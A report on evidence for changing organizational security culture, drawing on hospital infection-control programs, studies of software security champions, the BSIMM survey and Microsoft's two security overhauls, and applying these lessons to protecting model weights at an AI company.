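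*Determining cybersecurity culture maturity and deriving verifiable improvement measures* takes a similar approach in another company. It assesses how mature the company's security culture is, then examines what the company did in response and how those steps contributed to improvement. Such a study can connect survey results to particular decisions, but with only one company it is hard to tell what would have happened without those decisions.

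### Infection control in Michigan and England

Hospitals have a longer history of trying to change culture, and they can count infections and deaths as well as survey answers. But in *The effectiveness of strategies to change organisational culture to improve healthcare performance*, Parmelli, Flodgren and colleagues (2022) found no study that met their standards. They would have accepted randomized trials, controlled before-and-after studies and well-designed analyses of trends over time. Although the review is dated 2022, its last search was in October 2009, according to SUPPORT Summaries (2016), so it does not cover later work.

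One of the best-known successes is the Keystone project in Michigan, reported by Peter Pronovost and colleagues in 2006. More than 100 intensive care units tried to reduce bloodstream infections from central lines, tubes that doctors insert into large veins. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of use to 1.4, according to *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013). The project had no control group, but later research suggested the effect was probably real. In a randomized trial elsewhere, hospitals that used the program improved faster than the general trend.

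England tried to repeat this success between 2009 and 2011 in a program called Matching Michigan. More than 200 intensive care units joined in four successive groups. The first group started with 3.7 infections per 1,000 days, and by the end the rate across adult units was 1.48, a drop of 60%.

The program may not have caused this drop. Infections were falling just as fast in units still waiting to join under the staggered start, and outside intensive care, where the program did not operate. English hospitals had been under pressure to control infections for years, and most units would probably have improved anyway. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* adds that hospitals varied substantially in how they detected and reported infections, which makes the size of the drop less certain.

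To find out what happened inside the program, Dixon-Woods and colleagues observed 19 units for about 910 hours and interviewed 98 staff. Seventeen of the units took part in the program. One of these transformed its practices in response, five strengthened work they had already begun, and 11 changed little. Staff in those 11 often saw the program as one more government order about a problem they had already solved. One of the researchers had been the program's senior clinical lead, and the team defends the program's methods but criticizes how the program carried them out.

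### Checklists, feedback and leadership

Popular accounts often credit the Michigan project's success to a checklist of five precautions, such as washing hands and removing lines that a patient no longer needs. *The NASSS framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare* calls this a myth that ignores the project's complex social side. Michigan's units met every six months, compared their infection rates and worked on relations between doctors and nurses. In England, only eight of the 17 units understood that staff should use the checklist while inserting a line, and only two consistently used it that way.

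The English unit that changed most used the checklist together with infection figures and strong leadership. Its first figures were much worse than staff had expected, which convinced them that they had a problem. A young senior doctor then persuaded his colleagues to follow the checklist while a nurse watched, and he encouraged nurses to interrupt anyone who made a mistake, whatever their rank. Recorded infections later fell to zero.

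Each element made the others more useful. A nurse with a checklist can see when a senior doctor skips a step, but she may not speak up unless other senior doctors will support her. Without figures, those doctors may see no reason to change. But figures alone had little effect in some other units, where staff dismissed high rates as bad data or took low rates as proof that they could carry on as before.

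An AI company could give the second approver of a sensitive action a short checklist with a reminder to ask whether the request fits the requester's current project. The company could show each team how many of its approvals later proved unnecessary. Research leaders could submit their own requests to the same process and thank a junior colleague who turns one down.

The evidence for combining these elements comes mainly from staff in one hospital unit describing their own success. Many other English units reduced infections without fully adopting the program, so a team that already has good habits may need much less.

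### Other reasons for improvement

A company that surveys its staff before and after a security program may credit the program with gains it didn't cause. The error can be large. If every unit in England had joined on the same day, officials would probably have attributed the whole 60% drop to their program.

Staff turnover can raise an average even if nobody changes. The financial firm grew from 3,927 employees in 2006 to 8,220 in 2013, so at least 52% of the later staff were newcomers. If 10% of the original employees left each year (an invented rate), about 1,880 would remain in 2013. If those employees kept their average of 3.89, the newcomers would need an average of only 4.16, almost exactly what trained employees scored in 2013, to lift the firm to 4.10. The whole gain might have come from hiring people who already took security seriously. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers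 could not follow individuals to rule this out.

The mix of offices also changed. Johannesburg's share of responses fell from 44% in 2006 to 27% in 2013, while London's rose from 15% to 28%.

Companies often introduce technical changes and training at the same time. If a company gives everyone hardware security keys in the month it starts a course on phishing, stolen passwords will cause less trouble even if nobody remembers the course. A new login system can also reduce password sharing by removing the reason for it.

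Companies also tend to start security programs after a crisis, when results are likely to improve by chance. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If 100 equally careful teams each average four security mistakes a quarter, with random variation, the ten worst teams in one quarter will average about eight. If the company trains only those ten, they will probably average about four in the next quarter, and the training will appear to have halved their mistakes even if it had no effect.

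### A staggered rollout for an AI company

An AI company could reduce most of these problems by introducing a program to different teams at different times, as England did with its hospitals. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge design. The company would measure all teams from the beginning, so teams still waiting would show what happens without the program.

Suppose a company divides 24 teams into four groups of six and starts the program in one group each quarter, beginning in the second quarter. The company tracks the share of access permissions that nobody has used for 90 days. In the invented results below, asterisks mark the quarters when a group has the program.

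| Unused permissions | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 31%* | 28%* | 25%* | 22%* |
| Group B | 40% | 37% | 28%* | 25%* | 22%* |
| Group C | 40% | 37% | 34% | 25%* | 22%* |
| Group D | 40% | 37% | 34% | 31% | 22%* |

Every group falls by 18 points over the year. But the waiting groups fall by three points a quarter without the program, perhaps because of new access software, and this general trend accounts for 12 of the 18 points. The program accounts for the other six. With real, less tidy data, an analyst could estimate the effect from the equation

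*Y*ᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ₜ + *θD*ᵢₜ + *e*ᵢₜ.

*Y*ᵢₜ is the result for team *i* in quarter *t*, *a*ᵢ is the team's usual level, and *b*ₜ is the change that all teams share in that quarter. *D*ᵢₜ equals one if the team has the program and zero if it is still waiting, *θ* is the program's effect, and *e*ᵢₜ is random variation.

The company should draw the starting order at random. If the most enthusiastic teams volunteered to go first, their enthusiasm would look like an effect of the program, and if the most troubled teams went first, regression to the mean would look like one too. Including more teams makes it easier to rule out luck. Four teams starting one at a time have only 24 possible orders, so even the most striking result would have a one in 24 chance of arising by luck. With eight teams starting in pairs, that chance would fall to one in 2,520.

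A company should apply essential access limits everywhere at once, because it should not leave its model weights exposed for the sake of an experiment. It should stagger only the measures meant to change habits, such as checklists, team figures and coaching for team leaders. To learn whether coaching adds anything to the other two, it could give some teams all three measures together and others the checklists and figures first, with coaching six months later. Dividing the teams this way would leave fewer in each comparison and make the answers less certain.

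Teams waiting to start the program will hear about it from colleagues, and engineers will move between teams. If the waiting teams copy the new habits, the program will look less effective than it is. Dixon-Woods and colleagues warn that this may have happened in England, where the waiting units were not isolated from the campaign. The company can record who moves and separately analyze the people who stay on one team, which also helps to distinguish changes in people's habits from the effect of new hires.

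Someone outside each team should collect the figures, because teams may count in ways that favor them. Michigan asked infection specialists independent of the units to report infections, while England let each unit choose its own method. The company should also have someone observe and interview staff during the rollout. *How to study improvement interventions* recommends this because outcome figures alone do not explain why a program succeeded or failed.

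After the last group starts, no waiting teams remain for comparison. A one-year rollout can therefore detect quick changes in habits, but not changes in assumptions that take several years to shift. To detect those slower changes, the company still needs repeated surveys like the financial firm's. An outside firm could link each person's answers across the years without showing them to the employer, so the company could tell whether the results changed because employees changed their views or because people joined and left.

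## Field studies of security champions and embedded security engineers

Some software companies make someone inside each development team responsible for security. That person may be a security champion, who does the work part-time, or an embedded security engineer, a full-time specialist who joins the team. The companies hope for the same benefit as the English hospital unit that changed most, where the doctor who won over his colleagues worked beside them every day. Several researchers have watched champions and embedded engineers at work for months. Such studies reveal more than surveys do, but each usually covers only one company.

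### Four ways to divide the work

A company can also have a central team review everyone's work for security, or build safe defaults into the tools that all teams share. Suppose a researcher at an AI company pastes the password to the storage for checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, into a script that many colleagues can read. The table shows a typical version of each arrangement.

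| Arrangement | Who decides | Who pays | What happens to the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central review team | Security specialists, who can hold up a release | The security department pays for reviewers, and the research team bears the delay | A reviewer finds it at the next scheduled review and asks the researcher, who may have moved on, to fix it |
| Champion | The team's manager | The team, in working hours | The champion spots it in a colleague's code and they replace it that day, but a larger repair joins the team's task list |
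| Embedded engineer | The engineer and the team's manager, with appeal to the head of security | The security department, unless the team agrees to share the cost | The engineer replaces it herself and searches for others |
| Safe defaults | The group that runs the shared tools | That group, once for all teams | The tool gives each job a temporary pass, so the researcher has no password to paste |

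A central security team can refuse a manager who is in a hurry, but it often knows little about the work it judges. Beckers, Martin and Ozmore, in *Putting a Face to Software Security Champions*, quote a product manager who compared security people to "helicopter parents" because they flew in, objected loudly and left his team to work out the solutions. According to *Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* (2021), a review of research on building security into everyday development, programmers are less likely to see a champion as an outsider who hinders progress.

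Embedding security specialists in development teams can also clarify who is responsible for a security problem. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022) recommends mixed teams when developers refuse responsibility for security or nobody knows who has it. Some of its evidence comes from webinars in which practitioners say what they think works.

Safe defaults protect careless teams as well as careful ones. But they prevent only the mistakes their designers foresaw, and a default that blocks legitimate work may not last long.

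### Eight months inside one development team

*An Analysis of the Role of Situated Learning* (Tuladhar, Lende and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed account of how a champion changes a team. A doctoral student worked three days a week for eight months as a software engineer at an American company. His team had five software engineers and made two security products. About two months before he arrived, management had told the team to adopt secure development practices.

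Shortly afterwards, the company assigned one engineer from each product team to a "virtual" security team, in addition to their normal work. The engineer from the student's team had a strong background in security, so he was a champion with much of the expertise of an embedded specialist. For three months, he and one colleague worked through compliance tasks on their own. The team left these tasks out of its regular plan and called them "burning cycles". Despite the two engineers' considerable effort, the rest of the team worked as before.

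Progress began when the champion wrote a threat model, which describes how attackers might harm the product, and showed it to everyone. He then held three meetings in which each engineer privately scored the risk of every known flaw. People whose scores differed had to explain their reasoning. When one engineer tried to settle a disagreement by adopting the others' score, the lead engineer told him to defend his own or say why he had changed his mind.

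In one case, the team learned that a private cryptographic key was on a server anyone could reach over the internet. Some engineers replied at first that the company did not advertise the server. After the group discussed how an attacker could misuse the key, the champion and the lead engineer traced the problem to an old method of installing the product at customers' sites. The company had stopped using that method for customers years earlier but still used it to set up test machines. The champion, the lead engineers and the network engineers then moved the installation script to an internal server.

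The team also recorded 15 security problems outside the compliance work, approved eight for repair and scheduled six. It then postponed two of the scheduled repairs to handle urgent customer requests. In one planning meeting, after the team had accepted several security tasks, the lead engineer suggested adding "some real tickets" too. Outside the meetings, however, engineers working on unrelated features started to check what users typed into forms and asked colleagues where to find code for doing so.

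Tuladhar and colleagues attribute the change to engineers learning about security by applying it to their own product. The same team had ignored the same champion for three months, which supports this explanation. But the student also contributed by finding one of the first flaws and helping build demonstration attacks that persuaded the others, so a champion without such a helper might have achieved less. The study also had no comparison team.

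In an earlier study from the same university, *An Ethnographic Understanding of Software (In)Security and a Co-Creation Model* (Palombo, Ziaie Tabari and colleagues, 2020), two doctoral students worked inside a software company for a combined year and a half. They found that developers sometimes knowingly introduced or overlooked weaknesses because several parties with different responsibilities had a stake in the product. A poster from the project, *Ethnographic Study of Secure Software Development Processes in a Real Company* (2019), lists two justifications the students heard: attackers were unlikely to find a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, and fixing everything cost too much. An AI company can accept the second argument for minor flaws, but the first is weak against a state attacker with the staff and patience to search for old bugs.

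Palombo and colleagues conclude that security experts should work side by side with developers, and Tuladhar and colleagues agree. *Co-Creation in Secure Software Development* describes their work as successive years of fieldwork at one software company, so both conclusions probably come from the same firm. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between studies of different firms.

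### Whom to choose as a champion

Managers may be tempted to appoint the employee who follows the rules most faithfully. Becker, Parkin and Sasse (2017), in *Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture*, argue against relying on such people alone. They analyzed 608 survey responses from one large company. Each question described a dilemma taken from interviews with its staff, such as whether to share a login to get urgent work done. The answers placed people on a scale of attitudes to policy and sorted them into four types:

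- *Hierarchists* rely on existing rules and systems.
- *Individualists* find their own solutions.
- *Egalitarians* solve problems with their colleagues.
- *Fatalists* think their own actions make little difference.

The mix varied by division. Hierarchists made up about 63% of the sales and services division, compared with 40% across the company. Someone who repeats the rules would add little there, because most people already follow them. In operations, 55% of those with the strongest attitude to security were fatalists. Staff there understood the risks but may have concluded that security was somebody else's job. One of them wrote that teams shared logins because individual ones might not work, a fault a champion could ask the company to fix.

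Hierarchists were also the least likely to add written comments to their answers. About 25% did, compared with 43% of individualists. A company that appoints only loyal rule-followers may therefore hear little about rules that don't work. Becker and colleagues want champions who challenge policy as well as explain it. The survey is better evidence for variety among champions than for any particular choice of champion, because each person answered only three or four questions, some about attitude and others about type. It also measured people at only one point in time, and the researchers did not test whether different champions improved security.

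A security champion needs more than the right personality. Haney and Lutters study security advocates, specialists who try to persuade others to adopt good practices. They found in a survey of practitioners that the role requires customer service as well as advocacy, according to the summary in *Interventions for Long Term Software Security* by Weir, Becker and colleagues. A champion who answers a colleague's question within the hour will probably get more questions.

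Keeping champions takes continuing effort. In *Care and Feeding of Your Security Champion*, Jaatun and Cruzes (2021) use a case study of agile teams to propose steps for establishing and maintaining the role. They treat security practices as an innovation that needs a promoter in every team, since developers often fail to see why the practices matter to their project. *Facilitating Security Champions in software projects* surveyed 73 champions at a large Norwegian software house and interviewed 11. The champions' motives and descriptions of the job differed notably. A company may therefore need to ask each champion what would make the work worthwhile, since some will want a bonus and others a route into a security career or relief from other duties.

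### Workshops for teams without a specialist

Weir and colleagues designed a cheaper alternative for teams in which nobody knows enough to be a champion. They interviewed 15 experts from 14 organizations about what had worked best, and concluded that motivating developers mattered most. They then built a package of workshops that takes six hours over three months, and the lead researcher delivered it to teams at three organizations.

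The researchers interviewed participants before the workshops, immediately afterwards and a year after that. They report lasting improvements, even in teams with little or no security experience. For a team of eight, the package would take 48 working hours, a little more than one person's week. That is little enough time for an AI company to reasonably try it, but the evidence is weaker than the "proof" that Weir and colleagues claim. They had no untrained teams for comparison, so they used each team's earlier plans to estimate what would have happened without the workshops. The lead researcher also taught the workshops, and participants may have wanted to please him.

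Two failures that Weir and colleagues summarize suggest that outside consultants must offer solutions and be allowed to advise on how a team works. In one, 37 members of a large project received a single test attack and a workshop, but the consultant pointed out problems and offered few solutions. In the other, consultants challenged and taught an agile team of about 15 people but had no mandate to advise on how it organized its work. Pressure for new features crowded out security, which had no place in the team's routines.

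Developers interviewed for *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (2025), a study of the German software industry, described similar obstacles. They mentioned problems with processes and organization 34 times, complexity 32 times, and lack of knowledge or staff only five times. Developers may not recognize gaps in their own knowledge, so the last count could be too low. Still, the counts are a reason to examine how a team plans its work before giving it more security training.

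### What the BSIMM survey counts

The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) covers more companies than field studies, which examine a few teams in depth. Its staff have recorded which security activities companies carry out since 2008. Its organizers call the part-time helpers in development teams a "satellite" of the central security group. In *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, Weir, Migues and Williams used BSIMM data from 211 companies over 12 years to identify 11 common activities as a starting point and to argue for such a satellite.

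The survey's sample was never random. According to a 2009 presentation by the software security firm Cigital, the first edition drew on interviews with executives at nine of the 35 large security programs its authors knew of. Those programs were more than five years old on average. The survey therefore began with established programs at large firms and missed companies whose programs had collapsed.

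This selection can make a poor arrangement look successful. If 80 companies relied on champions and 20 on embedded engineers, and 40 of the champion programs and 16 of the embedded ones survived, a survey of survivors would find champions at 71% of the companies. Champions would look like the standard choice, although half of their programs failed, compared with a fifth of the embedded ones.

Global Security Mag's *BSIMM3 Release Doubles Software Security Measurement Data and Includes Measurements Over Time*, a report on the 2011 edition, gives an average of two full-time specialists per 100 developers at leading firms. But the same edition covered 786 specialists and 185,316 developers, or 0.42 specialists per 100 developers. The figures can both be right if firms with fewer developers had far more specialists per developer. The survey also counted 1,750 satellite members, about 2.2 for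 every specialist, so these firms as a group used part-time helpers to extend a professional staff.

McGraw, one of the founders of BSIMM, writes on the page *BSIMM* that the model is not a how-to guide. The model has had commercial ties throughout. *Infiltrating Security into Development* (Weir, Migues and colleagues) has two authors on the team that collects the model's data, and the security company Black Duck now offers BSIMM. An AI company can use it to find activities it has overlooked, but an activity's popularity is weak evidence that it stops attackers.

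### How these programs fail

A champion without protected time does security work only after everything else is done. The engineer observed by Tuladhar and colleagues kept his full share of normal tasks, and he admitted he lacked the time to demonstrate flaws he had reported earlier. If a manager promises a champion four hours a week, the team's plan should contain four fewer hours of other work. A company can also free engineers from all their normal work for a limited period, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

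Security champions can do little with their allotted time unless they also have some authority. In that team, anyone could report a flaw, but only lead engineers could approve its repair, and they set priorities with a vice president and the lead sales representative. A champion could instead be allowed to add one repair to each planning cycle without asking. For a serious flaw, such as an exposed key to model weights, the champion should be able to stop the work and call the security department.

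Volunteers leave, or lose interest when the job brings more complaints than thanks. A colleague who can take over and a written record of unfinished fixes both reduce the damage. Managers should also count security work in performance reviews, because a researcher who spends a tenth of her time on it will otherwise look a tenth less productive than her peers.

An embedded security engineer who shares a team's deadlines and lunches may come to see its shortcuts as reasonable and stop reporting them. The field studies contain no clear case of this, but embedding works because colleagues accept the engineer as one of their own, and that acceptance also creates the risk. The security department can limit the risk by deciding her pay and promotion and moving her to another team every year or two. If she moves too often, however, she will leave just as she has learned how the team's systems work.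 The champion in the field study had been with his team for more than a year and a half and still proposed solutions that did not fit the product.

Safe defaults can fail within days. Management asked the same team to install a scanner for known flaws in third-party code. The scanner found so many that it blocked engineers from adding their code to the product, so the team switched it off by default and opened a ticket to deal with the flaws later. A company could avoid this by blocking only new flaws at first and setting deadlines for fixing the old ones.

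### Forty champions or four engineers

An AI company with 40 research teams could appoint one security champion in each and give each champion 10% of a 40-hour week for security work. Together the champions would work 160 hours a week on security, roughly the same as four full-time embedded engineers.

| | 40 champions at 10% | Four embedded engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a week | 160 | 160 |
| Hours left after a one-hour weekly meeting for each person | 120 | 156 |
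| Hours left if half of them lose their security time before a release | 60 | 78 |
| Time one person needs for a 20-hour repair | Almost seven weeks | About half a week |
| Teams with a permanent member responsible for security | 40 | Four, if each engineer joins one team |

The table favors the champions because it assumes that they work as fast as specialists and that the engineers are just as likely to lose their security time, even though security is the engineers' whole job. The four engineers are clearly better for difficult repairs.

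Champions are better placed to notice problems because they read their colleagues' code every day and hear about new experiments before they start. Four embedded engineers could cover all 40 teams only by serving ten each, which would leave less than four hours a week per team and make them outsiders again. Each would also need access to ten secret projects, which weakens need-to-know rules and makes the engineer a valuable target for a spy. A champion needs no extra access because she already works on the project. Need-to-know also means that champions should not discuss the details of their teams' flaws in a shared chat channel.

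A champion program takes time from researchers, who are hard for an AI company to replace, while embedded engineers must be hired from outside or transferred from the security department. If the company has 40 champions who serve for two years on average, it has to train 20 new ones a year. It replaces embedded engineers less often, but when one who serves ten teams resigns, all ten lose their help.

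A mix would probably work best. Two engineers and 20 champions also add up to four full-time positions. The company could place the champions in the teams closest to model weights and valuable training methods, and they could pass difficult fixes to the engineers. The other 20 teams would depend on safe defaults.

### Teams whose code lasts a week

The company that Tuladhar and colleagues studied maintained its products for years, so a repair kept protecting customers for months. Much research code at an AI company, by contrast, exists to answer one question. If a researcher deletes a script after three weeks and the central team takes four to review it, the review comes too late. A champion who spends her four hours perfecting such code also wastes most of that time.

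Short-lived code can do lasting damage if it leaves data or credentials behind. The key stayed on the public server for years after the installation method it served had gone out of use. A failed experiment may leave a checkpoint in unprotected storage, a password in a shared notebook or an account that nobody closes. Champions in research teams should therefore focus more on where an experiment's data and credentials go than on the quality of its code. At the end of each project, they could spend half an hour deleting copies and closing access.

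Safe defaults suit this work particularly well if all large experiments run on shared computers. The software that starts a job can issue a credential that expires when the job ends, and save checkpoints only to protected storage. Researchers can still write untidy code, and the company does not need to review each script. Some experiments will need an exception, and an embedded engineer who understands both the research and the software can grant a narrow one before the team invents a workaround.

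Some experimental code works well enough that a colleague copies it and other teams build on it, and within months it may be part of the system that trains the next model. The company should require a full review when a second team adopts the code or when the code first handles the weights of an important model. The champion is the person most likely to notice when either happens, if her manager has left her time to look.

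## Microsoft: two security overhauls, in 2002 and 2023

Champions and embedded engineers change one team at a time, but Microsoft has twice tried to change how its entire workforce treats security, first in 2002 and again from 2023. Both attempts followed attacks that embarrassed the company. The first probably made Windows safer, but Microsoft still needed the second.

### The worms of 2001 and Gates's memo

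In the summer of 2001, Code Red, a worm (a program that spreads itself between computers), infected more than 300,000 machines in two weeks, including some at the US Departments of Defense and Justice. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software*, Microsoft bused engineers to its support center to help answer calls. A second worm, Nimda, struck a week after the September 11 attacks and left the company's reputation "at an all-time low", according to Redmond Magazine's *10 Years of Trust* (2012). Thurrott's *Programming Windows* recounts that in December the security firm eEye announced a flaw in Windows XP, which had been on sale for less than two months.

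Microsoft already had a team for such problems, the Secure Windows Initiative. It began with two or three people assigned to review all the code in Windows and report the flaws. Steve Lipner, who took charge of the team in 2001, calls that approach "completely naive" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. He shifted the team toward training developers and giving them procedures to apply themselves.

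In December 2001, the security engineer Michael Howard spent two hours explaining software flaws to Bill Gates and gave him a copy of his book on secure programming. Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that Gates wrote the following Monday to say he had read and loved it. On January 15, 2002, Gates told all full-time employees by email that "Trustworthy Computing" was now the company's highest priority and that they should choose security over new features when the two conflicted. His reasons were partly commercial, since he expected customers to avoid Microsoft's new internet services unless they trusted its software.

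The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo and mocked its example of good work, a change to the Outlook email program that Microsoft had made only after years of public humiliation. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted the memo as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year but thought it had a better chance than the others because it came from the top. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) warned that progress toward trustworthy software is harder to track than performance goals or a list of features.

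### Two months of training and code review

In February 2002, Microsoft stopped development in the Windows division so that its programmers could take security training and search their code for flaws. About 8,500 employees took part. Lipner put the effort at 1,400 to 1,500 person-years within two months, according to MCPmag's *Microsoft Exec Trustworthy Computing More than a Slogan* (2002). A finance executive estimated the cost at $100 million, which Lipner thought was probably too low.

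The company delayed its next server system, later named Windows Server 2003. Over the following months, the teams for SQL Server, Exchange, Office and other products took turns stopping normal development. Lipner told DevX that each team stopped for one to two months.

Such a campaign, which Microsoft called a security push, finds flaws in existing code but does not stop programmers from adding new ones the month after. In 2004, senior leaders therefore approved a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe how it accompanies a product from the first plans to the years after its release:

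- When planning begins, the central security team assigns the product team an adviser, known as its "security buddy".
- During design, the product team writes a threat model and lists every part of the product that an attacker could reach. It switches off features that few customers need.
- While programmers write the code, they run tools that detect common mistakes, feed the program malformed data to see whether it fails, and review one another's work.
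- Once the product is complete, the team conducts a security push that also covers old code carried over from earlier versions.
- Two to six months before release, the central team carries out a Final Security Review. Among other things, it rechecks bugs that the product team first considered security flaws and then dismissed.
- After release, the team studies each reported flaw to learn why the process missed it.

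Microsoft made the process mandatory for most software that businesses would use or that would connect to the internet, and required annual security training for the engineers involved. It kept the central team small so that product teams would remain responsible for fixing their own flaws. The team's final review gave management an assessment of the risk rather than simply a pass or fail, so the process still depended on managers acting on bad news.

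Lipner and Howard write that the pushes would have been much harder without active support from top management. This fits the survey evidence on leadership, though they were describing a program they helped run.

### The bulletin counts and what confounds them

Microsoft cited a drop in security flaws from Windows 2000 Server to its successor, Windows Server 2003, as proof that the overhaul had worked. It publishes security bulletins when it fixes flaws, and it reported that those rated "critical" or "important" fell from 40 to nine in the first 320 days each product was on sale, a drop of 78%. In an interview on its news site, Microsoft claimed 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in the first year. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives 62 bulletins against 24, or 61% fewer. The figures differ partly because one bulletin can fix several flaws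 and because the counts cover different periods or severities.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the largest drop. If both systems had produced bulletins at the same rate, independently of one another, a split as uneven as 40 to nine would occur less than once in 100,000 times. But several other things changed between the two releases:

- Microsoft had no formal severity ratings when Windows 2000 came out, so it rated those bulletins afterwards, when it already wanted to show improvement.
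- The new system came with more features switched off. This protects customers, but it can also lower the rating of a flaw that remains in the code.
- Outside researchers find many of the flaws, and their interest in a product varies. After the worms they may have searched harder, in which case the counts understate the improvement, or they may have spent their time on older systems that more companies used.

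For SQL Server and Exchange, Microsoft compared equal periods before and after a major update to the same product. Another weakness of such comparisons is that researchers tend to find the easiest flaws first, so the rate of discovery may fall as a product ages.

Lipner and Howard thought it "premature" to make conclusive claims and called their samples small. They also reported that the new system's web server needed only one bulletin in two years, for a part not installed by default. Code Red had attacked an earlier version of that server. The evidence makes it likely that the overhaul reduced flaws in the new products, though by an uncertain amount.

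Customers benefited more slowly. MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) predicted that the redesigned server systems would take several years to make up even half of those in use. In January 2003, the SQL Slammer worm infected tens of thousands of machines within minutes; their owners had not installed a patch that Microsoft had released months earlier.

### An ignored warning and a stolen key

Under the SDL, Microsoft examined products before releasing them to customers. Over the next two decades, it also began running a very large cloud service where governments and companies keep their email. Two later failures involved the systems that control who can log in.

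The news organization ProPublica reported in June 2024 that Andrew Harris, a Microsoft engineer, had found a weakness in 2016 in a product that lets employees sign in once and use many services. An intruder already inside a customer's network could exploit it to pose as a legitimate user. Harris spent years pressing for a fix. By his account, managers worried that a public warning would alert attackers and endanger government business, and that his stopgap would make signing in less convenient. Months after he left Microsoft in 2020, it emerged that Russian spies had used the weakness in the SolarWinds campaign, named after the software company whose product gave them their way in.

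Harris is a critic of his former employer, but former colleagues supported his account in interviews with ProPublica, and Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. The company replied that protecting customers was always its highest priority, much as Gates had written. If Harris is right, Microsoft's leaders repeated this principle while product managers weighed security against sales.

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email belonging to 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals. Investigators link the group to China. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Department of Homeland Security's Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, investigated. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online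 Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

The group had obtained a signing key, a secret number that the cloud service uses to mark login passes as genuine. Anyone who has the key can issue passes that the service accepts. Microsoft created this key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but it still worked in June 2023.

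### Seven reasons for calling the culture inadequate

The Board's first reason was a chain of avoidable errors. Microsoft replaced the keys for its business customers automatically, but still changed those for consumer accounts by hand. In 2021, a manual change contributed to a major outage, and the company stopped changing the consumer keys altogether. It had not built an automatic system to replace them, and it had no alert for old keys. A separate design flaw allowed a consumer key to open business email accounts. If Microsoft had retired the key or caught the flaw, the group could not have used this key to read the State Department's email.

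Replacing keys regularly limits the damage from a theft even when nobody notices it. If a company changes a key every 30 days, a stolen key remains useful for at most 30 days, and for 15 on average if the theft happens at a random time.

Second, Microsoft did not discover the theft. Analysts at the State Department noticed unusual access to mailboxes through an alert they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which relied on a detailed log. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers who paid for a premium license, so most other victims could not have seen the same signs. The Board recommended that cloud companies stop charging extra for such logs.

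Third, the Board found that other large cloud companies used protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, had rebuilt its login systems after a 2009 intrusion by attackers whom investigators connect to Storm-0558. This comparison makes the Board's judgment much stronger, because investigators can find avoidable errors after almost any breach, but here competitors had faced a similar threat and prepared for it.

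The fourth reason concerned a company that Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft gave one of that company's engineers corporate credentials without detecting that his laptop was compromised. Storm-0558 entered Microsoft's own network through him in 2021. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion led to the theft of the key, but it has no direct evidence and had not kept the logs that might have shown whether it did.

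The fifth reason was how Microsoft handled its own mistake. In September 2023 it published a blog post giving a probable explanation of how the key was stolen. Soon afterwards it realized that it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation. It admitted this to the Board in November but corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions. Before then, it had told the Board that the errors were "not material". Customers could meanwhile believe that Microsoft had found and closed the hole, because the bad news had, in Westrum's terms, reached the people in charge but gone no further.

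The Board's sixth reason was another intrusion, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024. Hackers whom the US government links to Russia's foreign intelligence service had entered the email accounts of Microsoft staff, and the company later found that they had also accessed some of its source code. The Board had not investigated this intrusion, so this reason carries less weight than the others.

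The seventh reason was Microsoft's importance. More than a billion people use its products, so the Board held it to the highest standard. This reason explains how much security the Board expected, but does not show what Microsoft's staff believed.

The Board inferred culture from decisions, as nuclear inspectors do when they judge attitudes by visible results. It did not survey employees or watch them at work. It acknowledged that any one of the failures might be understandable alone. The decision to stop changing keys is especially informative because somebody had to weigh the risk of another outage, after a recent and embarrassing one, against the theft of a key, which was only a possibility. Board member Rob Joyce also described decisions that gave security too low a priority as a root cause in Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, though he credited Microsoft with significant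 effort since.

### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced its second overhaul, the Secure Future Initiative (SFI), in November 2023, four months after it disclosed the intrusion. In its report the following spring, the Board urged the chief executive and directors to publish a plan with deadlines, hold leaders responsible for meeting it, and consider postponing new features. In May 2024, chief executive Satya Nadella told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, an instruction similar to the one Gates had given 22 years earlier.

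The new program tries to make managers follow that instruction by changing their incentives and whom they answer to. Microsoft said in May 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress against security plans. Every employee has a "Security Core Priority" that counts in performance reviews, according to Cyber Security News' *Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative*. An engineer who spends a month replacing an old login system can now cite that work as an achievement, whereas before she might have had to explain why she had built no features.

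Whether tying pay to security changes a decision depends on the size of the other rewards. Suppose an executive can earn a $1 million bonus, with 10% depending on security and 50% on sales (invented figures). Missing the security goal costs her $100,000. If postponing a product to meet that goal would cost her $125,000, a quarter of the sales portion, she earns more by releasing it on time. A company that uses pay this way should check whether the security share is large enough to matter in the hardest cases, and have someone outside the executive's department decide whether she met the goal.

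Microsoft has also appointed deputy chief information security officers (CISOs) for different parts of the business, and keeps a single register of risks. The register should bring decisions like the one to stop changing keys to someone who can challenge them. A deputy has to understand the product group well enough to spot such decisions, but needs a reporting line to the central CISO to oppose the group's leaders.

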